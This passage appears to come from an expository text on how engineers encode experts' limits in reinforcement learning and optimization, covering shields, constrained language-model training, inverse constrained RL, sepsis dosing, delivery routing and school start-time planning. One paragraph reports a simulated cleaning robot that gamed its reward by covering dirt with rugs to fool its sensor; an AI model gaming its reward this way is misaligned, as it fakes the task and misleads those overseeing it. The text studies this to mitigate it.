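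Limits on the chance of any violation are hard to train on directly. As Wachi and colleagues explain, researchers often use the fact that this chance can't exceed the average number of violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to set a cost for each step. For a 5 percent limit over a 20-week season, the cost is 0.9975 for a week with a violation and −0.0025 for a week without one. A season's total is then the number of violations minus 0.05, so keeping the average total at or below zero keeps the chance of any violation at or below 5 percent. This can be stricter than the stated limit. If every season with violations has ten of them, the method allows only one such season in 200, although the limit would permit one in 20.

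### Blocking forbidden actions

When a limit is stated as "never", an engineer can prevent the action instead of teaching the system to avoid it. A program called a shield checks each action before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a version that removes every unsafe action from the list of options before the system chooses. If the wheat field has already had 140 kilograms this season, the shield removes every dose above 10 kilograms. The limit holds whatever the grain price, and it holds even during training, when a Lagrangian system is still breaking the limit to find the right multiplier.

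A shield must also account for what an action leads to. A tractor that has driven into a wet corner may have no way out over dry ground, so the shield must block the turn into the corner. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count an action as safe only if a safe next action exists in every situation it could lead to. Checking this requires a model that covers everything relevant to safety, including the worst plausible disturbances. Without such a model, they say, hard guarantees are unavailable. Enforcing the limit on total nitrogen requires only addition, but a shield against fertilizer runoff would need to account for any rain that might fall.

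Krasowski and colleagues also tested two alternatives to removing unsafe actions in advance. One replaces an unsafe choice with some safe action, and the other moves it to the nearest safe one. All three methods kept a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Combining the safety check with a penalty each time it intervened improved training further. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the system should learn from the action it carried out, not just the one it proposed.

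A shield blocks actions listed as unsafe, so it depends on that list being accurate and complete. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that an error in the shield can rule out the best safe action. Leaving an unsafe action off the list is worse for the expert, because the shield will allow it.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example of the difference between blocking a behavior and discouraging it. A simulated robot earned reward for floor cells that looked clean to a sensor, and it learned to cover dirt with rugs. Osei penalized two tricks, covering dirt and ending the session while still carrying dirt. The robot stopped using rugs and took two of the four units of dirt to the bin, but it ended the session carrying a third unit. Osei proved that a hard cap of K tricks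 per session would guarantee that the sensor's count exceeded the real cleaning by at most K in every session, but tested only the penalty. Both methods depend on knowing the tricks in advance, as Osei did.

### Constrained training of language models

Developers can use the same approach to limit how often a language model gives harmful answers. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model scores how helpful an answer is and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that this method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee.

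The coin-toss problem appears here too, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of Safe RLHF training. Its method counts only the harm above zero, so safe answers can't offset harmful ones, and it left only a few unsafe answers per batch. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead limits the average harm, because enforcing the limit on every answer would make training brittle. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average exceeds the limit, which avoids having to tune a multiplier.

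Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same request and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. That division can cancel the multiplier on a penalty. Suppose the reward for an answer is 1 minus its probability of being harmful, and two answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, so their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting a penalty of 4 times that probability changes the rewards to 0 and −2, a gap five times as large. After the division, the two answers score 1 and −1 with or without the penalty, so the higher multiplier has no effect.

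In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) avoid this by standardizing the reward and each cost separately before using the multipliers to combine them. They tested the method on a driving benchmark whose score for a scene drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or breaks certain other rules. Training directly on that score lowered the average from 0.651 to 0.612 on real scenes, probably because a score of zero gives the system no indication of how to improve. Treating the main rules as constraints, with a target of 99 percent compliance, raised it to 0.774. A rule that is absolute in the evaluation may therefore be easier to learn as a separate constraint than through a score that drops to zero when the rule is broken.

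However, the trained car did not reach the targets. On the same scenes, it avoided causing collisions 95.7 percent of the time and stayed in the drivable area 92.8 percent of the time. Ramirez and colleagues warn that meeting a constraint on training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data. A limit that an expert says must never be broken also needs a check on each action.

A constraint also depends on accurate measurement of the quantity it limits. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a model that answers requests containing text and images, with limits of 10 percent on harmful help and 10 percent on refusing legitimate requests. A second model estimated both rates. It put refusals at 18 percent when the labelled rate was 2 percent, so the multiplier kept rising and discouraged refusals that were already rare. The limits reduced harmful answers on test prompts only from 8.9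 percent to 7.6 percent. After Han corrected the estimates using labelled examples, the rate fell to 4.8 percent.

Han shows that when a measurement reads too high by some amount, a multiplier that settles will hold the true rate below the limit by that amount. If the limit for a wheat field is 150 kilograms, the field gets 140 when the spreader's meter reads 10 kilograms too high and 160 when it reads 10 too low, though the records show no violation.

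### Cooling two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of imposing experts' limits on a real plant. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, to control the cooling at a university and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both sites already had a controller that followed hand-written rules.

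Every five minutes the learning system chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. After many discussions with Trane and the facility managers, the team gave it 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what the sensors observed. An action limit might cap one chiller's temperature setting at 42°F, and an observation limit might require the water to stay at or below 45°F over the coming minutes. The system could always obey the action limits because it controlled the settings. The observation limits also depended on the weather and on how much cooling the building needed, so no one could guarantee they would be met.

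The managers would tolerate a small amount of violation of the observation limits, which makes a penalty sound suitable. But Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values out of anyone. They used a filter instead:

1. The program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey all the action limits.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the 24 limited observations for each combination.
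3. The program discards a combination if the average prediction plus the standard deviation of the ten predictions exceeds any limit. (For lower limits it does the reverse.)
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. One time in 20 it tries something promising but less certain, to learn more.

If the limit is 45°F, a combination passes when the networks predict an average of 44.5°F with a standard deviation of 0.3°F. A combination with a prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 1°F fails despite its lower average. The margin is fairly thin, because a combination right at the edge of the filter would break the limit about one time in six if the errors followed a normal curve with the predicted standard deviation.

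Some limits covered longer periods than the networks could predict. One prohibited switching chillers on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. So the team wrote separate rules for the number of chillers, based on expert advice and past data.

The learning system and the old controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and found that the learning system saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. They had tuned the old controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an average plant. Both controllers kept to the observation limits most of the time, at about the same rate, and nobody had seen the old controller's violations as a reason to replace it.

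Some of those limits were too tight. The team found other wrong limits when the filter left no permitted action, because limits that looked reasonable individually ruled out every action when combined. The system then handed control back to the old controller while the team and the managers worked out which limits were necessary. The team also regularly compared the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the old controller had done something sensible that the limits prohibited the new one from doing, so the team relaxed those limits with Trane's help.

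It also mattered which quantity a limit referred to. At times the chillers' own sensors read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which the team used to check the 45°F limit. The system learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which gave 45°F at the main sensor. If the managers had written the limit for the chiller settings, the plant would have wasted energy making water colder than they needed. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the 47°F setting would have made the water too warm.

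Luo and colleagues stress that facility managers can easily tell whether a situation breaks a limit, but find it very difficult to list every limit in advance, especially in mathematically exact form. The managers had never needed to do this before. One of their temperature limits turned out to be a nested formula of minimums and maximums involving six other quantities.

Most of the mistakes the team describes were limits that were too strict. These are easier to find than missing limits, because the system runs out of actions or does worse than the old controller. To find a missing limit, someone has to see the system do something and recognize that it is wrong, so it probably helped that Trane and the researchers could each switch the system off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

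## Can constraints be inferred from experts' past decisions?

An expert's records contain evidence of the limits they keep to, even limits they never mention. Ten years of fertilizer records might show that the agronomist never applied more than 150 kilograms of nitrogen, although the profit formula gives 175 as the best amount. Inverse constrained RL uses such records to infer the limits that could explain them. It could find limits that nobody thought to ask about, and it takes almost none of the expert's time.

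### Where the optimizer goes and experts don't

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop that these methods usually follow:

1. The engineer fixes a reward function, such as profit.
2. A program trains a policy to maximize it, at first without any constraint.
3. The program looks for situations and actions that the policy chooses and the experts don't.
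4. It marks those as costly or forbidden.
5. It retrains the policy with constrained RL and goes back to step 3, until the policy behaves like the experts.

In their illustration, the reward favours the shortest path across a grid, but the expert takes a detour. The first policy goes straight across, so the program forbids an area on that path. The second policy finds another shortcut, and the program forbids part of that path too. The loop ends when the expert's detour is the shortest path still allowed.

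The same procedure works for the wheat field. Suppose the only possible rates are 100 kilograms, which earns 1300, 125 (1362.5), 150 (1400), 175 (1412.5) and 200 (1400), and the agronomist chose 150 in each of ten seasons. The first policy picks 175, so the program forbids it. Now 150 and 200 tie at 1400, and a policy that sometimes picks 200 still differs from the agronomist, so the program forbids 200 too. The next policy picks 150, as the agronomist did, and the loop stops.

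### How likely a constraint makes the records

Real experts don't always pick the option with the highest reward, so a missing action might be missing by chance. Most methods therefore ask how probable each possible constraint would make the records. The usual formula is the maximum-entropy likelihood:

p(D | C) = product over i of [ exp(α r(τᵢ)) × 1_C(τᵢ) / Z_C ]

Z_C = sum over every possible τ of [ exp(α r(τ)) × 1_C(τ) ]

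D is the set of expert records, C is the proposed constraint, and each τ is a trajectory, such as one season's decisions, with total reward r(τ). α sets how strongly the expert favours higher rewards. When α is zero, the expert chooses among the permitted trajectories at random, and when it is very large, they almost always take the best one. The indicator 1_C(τ) is 1 if the trajectory keeps to the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation in the records rules a constraint out. Dividing by Z_C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The name "maximum entropy" refers to spreading the probability as evenly as possible, given the expert's preference for reward.

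Because the reward is fixed, the numerator is the same for every constraint that the recorded decisions satisfy, and only the denominator, Z_C, changes. The likelihood therefore rises most when the constraint forbids high-reward trajectories that no expert took.

With α at 0.1 per unit of profit, the formula gives these results for the ten wheat seasons:

| Forbidden rates | Chance of choosing 150 in one season | Chance of choosing it in all ten |
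|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | about 4 in 100 million |
| 175 | 49% | about 9 in 10,000 |
| 175 and 200 | 98% | 79% |
| 125, 175 and 200 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the last row, forbidding 125 makes the records slightly more probable, although the agronomist has nothing against 125 and had no reason to choose it. Under this formula, the records are most probable when everything the expert didn't do is forbidden. Engineers counter this problem by penalising each extra constraint, or by no longer adding constraints when the improvement gets small.

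The result depends heavily on the stopping threshold. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, measure the improvement as the average rise in log-likelihood per record, and give 0.01 to 2 as the effective range for the threshold in earlier research. In the wheat example, forbidding 175 adds 1.00, forbidding 200 adds 0.68 and forbidding 125 adds 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the method would find exactly the right limit. With a threshold of 0.01 it would also forbid 125, and with a threshold of 2 it would find no limit.

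Real problems have too many situations to test one by one, so newer methods train a neural network, φ, to estimate the probability that an action is allowed in a situation. Training raises φ for the experts' steps and lowers it for the current policy's steps. Once the policy behaves like the experts, these adjustments cancel and learning stops. The product of φ over a trajectory's steps replaces the indicator of whether the whole trajectory is allowed.

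Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out two weaknesses in that product. One doubtful step can cause an entire trajectory to be rejected, which makes the policy too cautious. If each of a season's 20 weekly steps is 95 percent likely to be allowed, the whole season has only a 36 percent chance of being allowed. The policy is not cautious enough when φ is near 0.5, meaning the program's estimate doesn't settle whether a step is safe, and the reward is high. In the wheat example, 175 starts with about 3.5 times the weight of 150, so it remains the more likely choice even after its weight is halved. Their method, SafeQIL, instead values each step separately. It lowers an unfamiliar step's value if that value exceeds the value of the nearest step in the records, and gives credit for actions that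 lead back to familiar situations.

### A limit, a hidden cost or a habit?

Suppose all the records come from years when grain sold at 0.20 and nitrogen cost 1. Two explanations fit them perfectly. The farmer may have a hard limit of 150, or may have no limit but count nitrogen as costing 2, perhaps adding 1 per kilogram for labour and pollution, which also makes 150 the best rate. This is an identifiability problem, because more records from the same conditions can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same decisions.

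Changed conditions can. The table shows the rate that four explanations predict at different prices.

| Explanation | Grain 0.20, nitrogen 1 | Grain 0.30, nitrogen 1 | Grain 0.20, nitrogen 2 | Grain 0.20, nitrogen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never goes above 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 125 |
| Adds 1 to the cost of every kilogram | 150 | 167 | 125 | 100 |
| Adds 1 to the cost of each kilogram above 150 | 150 | 167 | 150 | 125 |
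| Applies 150 out of habit | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

A year with grain at 0.30 distinguishes the hard limit from the hidden cost, but distinguishing the limit from a habit requires a year when nitrogen is very expensive. Real records include price changes, but the weather, the crop variety and the person making the decision may have changed in the same year. An engineer whose records lack the right years can ask the agronomist what they would do at those prices. The answer matters because a system that learned a penalty, unlike one that learned a ban, will exceed the limit once the gain is large enough.

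Past decisions also provide little evidence of limits that the expert's best choice would satisfy anyway. If the agronomist's ceiling were 190, the usual best rate of 175 would fall below it, and a method that looks for the smallest set of constraints would leave the ceiling out. The omission would matter only when nitrogen fell to 0.20 and the optimizer chose 195.

Inverse constrained RL reduces the ambiguity by treating the reward as known. Liu and colleagues warn that inferring rewards and constraints together makes the ambiguity much worse. But any error in the assumed reward can then be mistaken for a constraint. For example, if the profit formula omits labour, the program will attribute the agronomist's restraint to a ceiling that may not exist.

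Ordinary inverse RL has the opposite bias, because it explains everything through the reward. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used it to infer what intensive care doctors consider when they sedate patients and take them off a ventilator. Hospital clinicians helped define a reward with seven weights, which the researchers tried to estimate from treatment records using two algorithms. The first never converged. Yu and colleagues attributed this to features such as length of stay, which also depended on bed shortages and doctors' personal strategies. The second algorithm's estimates implied that doctors paid more attention to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygen measures. That may be right, but doctors might also treat the oxygen criteria as limits that they nearly always meet. The records would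 then contain few cases in which they traded oxygen against anything else, so its weight would be hard to estimate.

Such conclusions are hard to check because nobody has a list of the limits that real experts obey. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore test methods on simulated experts. They add a known constraint to a task, train a system to perform the task within that constraint, and give each method records of the system's behavior. They then measure how often the resulting policy breaks the constraint and how much reward it collects before doing so. Success on this test shows that a method can recover the limits of an expert trained to maximize a known reward, but a human expert, such as an agronomist, may not fit that description as well.

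### Experts with different aims

Observing experts with different goals can sometimes substitute for observing a change in prices. If one farmer wants the highest yield and another wants the least pollution, but neither ever drives on wet soil, a shared constraint explains this better than either farmer's preferences.

A method from Lindner and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues describe, allows any mixture of the behaviours the experts have shown and forbids everything else. It doesn't require knowing anyone's reward, but it is very restrictive. If one farmer applies 100 kilograms of nitrogen and another applies 150, it would allow any average rate in between but reject 90, even if 90 were safe.

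Shah and colleagues' method, MOCI, tries to separate experts' goals from the constraints they share. It sorts the records of their decisions into groups, estimates what each group values, and forbids a place if doing so makes all the records together sufficiently more probable. It then repeats these steps with the new constraint in place. The main test used simulated routes across a grid of 36 cells, ten from a traveller who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. MOCI correctly forbade the water, but also some dry cells that neither traveller had visited.

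Over 50 repetitions of a similar test, the method found 95.5 percent of the forbidden cells on average, and about 13 percent of the cells it forbade were allowed. When Shah and colleagues made it assume that all the routes came from one type of traveller, the figures were 93.5 and 14 percent, so recognizing two types helped only slightly. The engineer must also set the number of types in advance, and the method looks only for absolute bans. Its mistake with the dry cells would be hard to avoid on a farm, because a practice that no expert happened to try looks the same in the records as one they all refuse to try.

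Experts may also obey different limits from one another. The survey describes a method by Qiao and colleagues that first sorts records by which expert probably produced them, then infers a separate constraint for each group. Another method, by Papadimitriou and Brown, uses records ranked from better to worse. This could help where some of the experts' decisions were poor, but someone has to do the ranking.

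### Learning limits from sepsis records

Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) applied the idea to real treatment records in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*. They first examined a policy trained without constraints on a reward based on the SOFA organ-failure score. In 21.0 percent of cases, the policy changed its recommended dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one four-hour period to the next. Doctors made changes that large in 2.45 percent of cases. Typical doses are only 0.1 to 0.2, and abrupt changes can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure.

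The usual loop involves running an unconstrained policy to observe what it does, which can't be done on patients. Fang and colleagues therefore trained a model on past records to predict both the next treatment and the patient's response. They set an unrealistically high target for the total reward, had the model generate short treatment sequences aimed at that target, and treated these sequences as violations. A second model, the Constraint Transformer, then learned a cost that was low for the doctors' treatment and high for the generated sequences. Its input includes the patient's history as well as their present condition, because doctors had given different doses to patients whose current readings were the same. A constrained RL algorithm then used the cost to train a new policy.

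Nobody checked whether the generated sequences were unsafe. The method treats anything that seems to do better than the doctors as breaking a rule, so it would also count a real improvement in treatment as a violation.

The constrained policy never recommended a dose or a change above 0.75. But its highest dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the typical range, and a fixed cap of 0.11 on every patient would pass the same test. Doctors went above 0.75 in 2.27 percent of cases, and the policy would give far less than they do to the patients who receive the most. Fang and colleagues say the policy isn't overly conservative, but their comparison is weak evidence for this, because the other policy, trained on a hand-written limit, gave almost no vasopressor.

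To judge whether the policy was good for patients, Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who had survived and patients who had died. They compared the policy's dose for each patient with the dose the doctor gave, and selected the half of the patients for whom the two doses were closest. The policy's score is the share of that half who survived, so a policy unrelated to survival would score about 50 percent.

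A policy can do well on this score by giving every patient the treatment that milder cases get. Suppose that 100 survivors were moderately ill and received a dose of 0.1, while 100 patients who died were severely ill and received 0.6. A policy of giving everyone 0.1 would score 100 percent, even without evidence that the lower dose would have saved anyone. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real concern. The policy with the hand-written limit, which gave almost no vasopressors, scored 59.9 percent on vasopressor doses, compared with 51.5 percent for the original unconstrained policy.

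The Constraint Transformer policy scored 60.0 percent on fluids and vasopressors combined, compared with 51.2 percent for the original policy. Most of that gain came from a different learning algorithm, which scored 58.9 percent without any constraint. The learned constraint added 1.1 points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

Other measures disagreed. Fang and colleagues compared ten policies using two standard techniques for estimating a policy's reward from old records. Weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's, ranked the constrained policy best, while the doubly robust estimator, which adds a model of expected outcomes, ranked it worst. The constrained policy's vasopressor doses also had the largest typical error relative to the doctors' doses, at 1.13, while giving no drug at all had an error of 0.32. If the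 policy's doses never exceeded 0.11, its error on the same patients couldn't be above 0.43, so the reported maximum dose and the reported error can't describe the same policy in the same units.

Fang and colleagues assume that the doctors were optimal in following the constraints and maximizing the reward, but acknowledge that this may not hold. Their records include patients who died, and some doses may reflect staff shortages or local custom. The learned cost rose with patients' death rates, which Fang and colleagues take as a sign that it reflects the quality of treatment. But it also rose with SOFA scores and lactate, so it may partly reflect how ill the patients were.

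### Driving like an experienced courier

Amazon ran a much larger test of learning from experts' records in 2021. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the 9,184 delivery routes that the company released, all driven in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. The routes averaged more than 140 stops. Researchers could learn from 6,112 of them and had to predict the order of stops on the other 3,072. The organizers wanted routes that reflected the "tacit knowledge" of experienced drivers, who may know where to park or which street is too narrow for a van.

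The score measured how far a proposed route differed from the one the driver took:

score = (difference in the order of stops) × (travel-time cost of the edits) / (number of edits)

The edits are the changes needed to turn one route into the other. Dividing their total penalty by the number of edits gives the average penalty per edit, so swapping two neighbouring houses matters less than swapping two distant ones. Lower scores are better, and an identical route scores zero.

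One successful approach was inverse optimization. After the contest, *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which the engineer knows the constraints and infers the objective, the reverse of inverse constrained RL. A route had to visit every zone once and return to the depot. The objective was to minimize the sum of unknown weights on the links between zones, with a low weight for a link that drivers like to use. The program started with straight-line distances as the weights and found the route with the lowest total weight. It then lowered the weights of links that only the driver had used, raised the weights of links that only its own route had used, and repeated this over the training routes.

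The basic version scored 0.0535. Scroccaro and colleagues then looked for patterns in the zone codes that Amazon's planners had assigned. Drivers tended to finish one group of zones with related codes before starting the next, and consecutive zones often had codes that differed by a single letter or number. Adding penalties for breaking these patterns, along with a better-suited algorithm, improved the score to 0.0302, which would have placed second among the 48 models that qualified for the final.

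*Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) treats the zones more like words in a sentence. Its model estimates which zone comes next from the ones before it. For example, after C-17.3D, C-17.2D, C-17.1D and C-17.1E, it might give a high probability to C-17.2E. The program evaluates how each choice would affect the rest of the route, and ordinary routing software then arranges the stops within each zone.

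| Approach | Score |
|---|---|
| Winning entry: ordering rules taken from past routes, plus a search for short routes | 0.0248 |
| Inverse optimization with zone-code patterns | 0.0302 |
| Sequence model | 0.0374 |
| Basic inverse optimization | 0.0535 |
| Existing model trained only to find short routes (scored on the training routes) | 0.11 |

The models clearly learned something about how drivers work, but perhaps not what the organizers had in mind. Amazon had altered stop coordinates to protect customers' privacy, which made preferences about individual stops hard to learn. The same zone code could also refer to different places on different routes, yet Wu and colleagues found that training separate models for each location made little difference. Their model could therefore do well without information about particular streets. Much of what it learned was the order of Amazon's own codes,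 which a planner could probably have explained in a few minutes.

Amazon partly addressed the problem of imperfect experts by grading the training routes as high, medium or low quality, using delivery defects and other measures related to driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. Wu and colleagues left out the 102 low-quality routes, and the winners gave high-quality routes more weight than medium ones. All the test routes were high quality, so resembling them is better evidence of a good route than resembling whatever a driver happened to do.

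But the score doesn't measure delivery time, missed parcels or safety. A route that differs from the driver's scores worse than an exact copy, even if it is just as good or better, and a model loses points for not copying a detour that the driver took around a blocked road. A depot could test whether the learned routes are better by alternating them with its usual routes from day to day, as the cooling study did with its two controllers, and comparing the hours worked and the parcels delivered. It could also ask the drivers where they left the proposed route, and why.

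## Does repeated expert critique find the constraints that were left out?

A depot that asked its drivers where they left a proposed route, and why, would learn about limits its model had missed. In a critique loop, an engineer does this repeatedly, showing an expert one optimized plan after another and adding each objection to the specification. TEIRESIAS, the Stanford tool that traced a rejected diagnosis back to a faulty rule, was an early version.

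### The loop, step by step

1. Run the optimizer with the current objective and limits.
2. Show the expert the plan and the conditions it is meant for.
3. Record any objection in the expert's own words, with the reason.
4. Decide whether the objection points to a missing limit, a wrong weight or a one-off exception.
5. Change the specification or, for an exception, only this plan.
6. Run the earlier cases again. Check that the new specification still allows the plans the expert accepted and rules out or avoids the ones they rejected.
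7. Return to step 1.

In step 4, if the expert would accept the plan for a much larger gain, the problem is probably a weight. If they wouldn't object to the same plan next year, it is probably an exception.

Suppose the optimizer for the wheat field now also chooses the dates and sizes of the doses, and the objective charges 10 per hectare for each trip with the spreader. A made-up run might go like this:

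| Proposal | Agronomist's objection | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 175 kg in one dose | The crop will fall over | At most 150 kg a season |
| 150 kg in one dose in early March | The young crop can't take up that much, and rain will wash it out | At most 60 kg per dose |
| 60, 60 and 30 kg on three consecutive days | The same again | At most 60 kg in any three weeks |
| The same doses, three weeks apart | The third trip isn't worth it | Raise the charge per trip |
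| Two doses of 60 kg, the second on 14 April | The contractor is away that week | Move this trip only |

The third proposal stays within the new limit but defeats its purpose, because the engineer wrote down the limit but not the reason for it. The fourth objection is about how much the objective should charge for each trip. Going from 120 to 150 kilograms adds 48 to profit, so an agronomist who would skip the third trip must value a saved trip at 48 or more. Going from 60 to 120 adds 204, so if they still want the second trip, the charge should be between 48 and 204.

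Step 6 can also correct a limit. If the agronomist accepted 160 kilograms last year on a field with poorer soil, the new ceiling of 150 would rule out a plan they were happy with. The engineer would then know to make the ceiling depend on the soil.

### What extreme plans reveal, and what they hide

Nobody spreads fertilizer on three consecutive days, so the agronomist never had a reason to rule it out, and ten years of records would contain no example of it. The optimizer proposes it because the objective doesn't penalize it. Plans that score higher by violating an omitted constraint are the first ones the expert sees, and they tend to be easy to judge. Inverse constrained RL has to infer why experts avoid such plans, but in a critique loop the engineer can ask the expert directly.

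The same mechanism hides any limit that the optimizer's solution doesn't break under current conditions, such as the nitrogen ceiling in a year when nitrogen costs 2. The engineer can reveal more limits by running the optimizer under conditions nobody expects, such as free nitrogen or very expensive labour, and showing the expert the results.

No number of rounds proves that the loop is finished. If the expert has a fixed list of limits and each objection reveals one, the loop must end, but nobody knows how long the list is. Suppose the engineer freezes the specification, draws fields and prices at random, and the agronomist accepts 30 plans in a row. With 95 percent confidence, that shows only that the agronomist would object to fewer than about 10 percent of such plans. Lowering that limit to below 1 percent would take about 300 acceptances in a row, and the result still wouldn't cover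 conditions outside the range the engineer drew from.

### Boston: wide consultation and one late proposal

Working with overlapping research teams, two American school districts have used optimizers to choose when each school starts. Start times affect the budget because one bus can serve several schools if they start at different times.

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the work in Boston. From 2016 the district consulted people about their broad values and arrived at four main objectives, to be pursued equitably: having fewer high school students start before 8:00, having fewer elementary students finish after 4:00, giving priority to schools with high special education needs, and saving money on buses to spend in classrooms. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. The chosen plan cut the share of high school students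 starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 percent, and of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. In December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved the policy behind it.

The consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, according to law professor Ellen Goodman's essay in The Regulatory Review, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. But it hadn't effectively described how the changes would affect students' schedules. When families saw the actual times, more than 8,000 people signed a petition against them. The district withdrew the plan within weeks, and the superintendent wrote that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017).

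None of the four objectives limited how far a school's start time could move. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the plan would have changed 85 percent of schools' start times, with a median change of one hour. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) counted 17 schools that would open at least two hours earlier. One elementary school's day would have ended at 1:55 instead of 4:10, so working parents would have needed more than two extra hours of care. Most parents could have explained this problem, but a survey about preferred start times is a poor way to learn about it.

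WBUR also describes a case where the plan broke a limit that officials had stated. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, but the plan moved the Henderson School's start time from 8:30 to 7:15. The Henderson teaches children with special needs alongside others, and one three-year-old there, who was fed through a tube overnight, needed almost two hours to get ready. Bertsimas and colleagues combined the district's objectives in a weighted average, so other gains could outweigh the priority for special education. That may be what happened to the Henderson. A hard limit on its start time would have prevented the change.

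District officials and researchers revised the plan together before its release. In one case, the optimizer's results led to a stricter rule. The education news site K-12 Dive reports that students could once be expected to walk half a mile to a bus stop. When the algorithm showed that shorter walks for younger children would cost little, the district changed its policy, and most students now walk no more than a fifth of a mile. But families, who knew most about the disruption, first saw a full schedule nine months before it was due to start. WBUR found that the district's suggestions to help them cope included after-school programs and transfers, but not rerunning the algorithm for a single school.

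Another round might not have saved the plan. According to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017), the superintendent argued at a meeting that real change was impossible without affecting most schools. Goodman thinks a new run with more weight on stability might have won more support, though the result would have been somewhat less equitable, but also that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however it was explained. Some objections probably came from families losing a favourable start time, and the researchers noticed that most critics at one meeting came from wealthier areas. But the NAACP, a civil rights organization, also opposed the plan, because poorer households would find it harder to adjust.

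### San Francisco: many proposals, quickly

Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian on San Francisco's schedules. According to an article from UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, they replaced the detailed bus model with a simpler approximation, which cut the time to produce a schedule from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. They also built a spreadsheet in which officials could tick constraints and see the best schedules that satisfied them. They aimed to find schedules that were "good enough" for the bus budget and let officials choose among them. The district contacted Delarue in December 2020 and had its new start times by April 2021.

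The team's paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, reports that the project updated the schedules of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year. However, of the 127 schools covered in the district's press release (SFUSD, 2021), 48 still kept their start time and 15 moved by an hour or more. The release also forecast savings of only about $3 million a year.

The paper cites a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff as evidence that the approach worked. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a release from the journal's publisher, says a majority approved of the changes. However, *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student poster on the survey, reports only 6,304 responses. The 27,000 may have been the number of people invited, which would make the response rate about 23 percent. That would fit the poster's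 response rates for individual schools, which range from under 10 to almost 50 percent.

Average satisfaction in Patel's data was 3.26 out of 5, slightly above neutral. It was 4.09 among parents who got their first choice of start time and 1.84 among those who got their third. The survey went only to elementary and K-8 schools (SFUSD, 2022), not to high schools, whose students were supposed to benefit most. The survey is decent evidence that many families could accept the result, but it can't show that another way of choosing the schedule would have satisfied them less.

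### How much was the method?

The two cities differed in much more than the method:

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Schools whose start time changed | 85% | 62% of the 127 counted |
| Median change | 1 hour | 15–30 minutes (40–50 among schools that moved) |
| Time to compute a schedule | 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| State law requiring later starts | No | Yes |
| Old schedule when the plan came out | In use | Unused for over a year |
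| Outcome | Withdrawn | Adopted |

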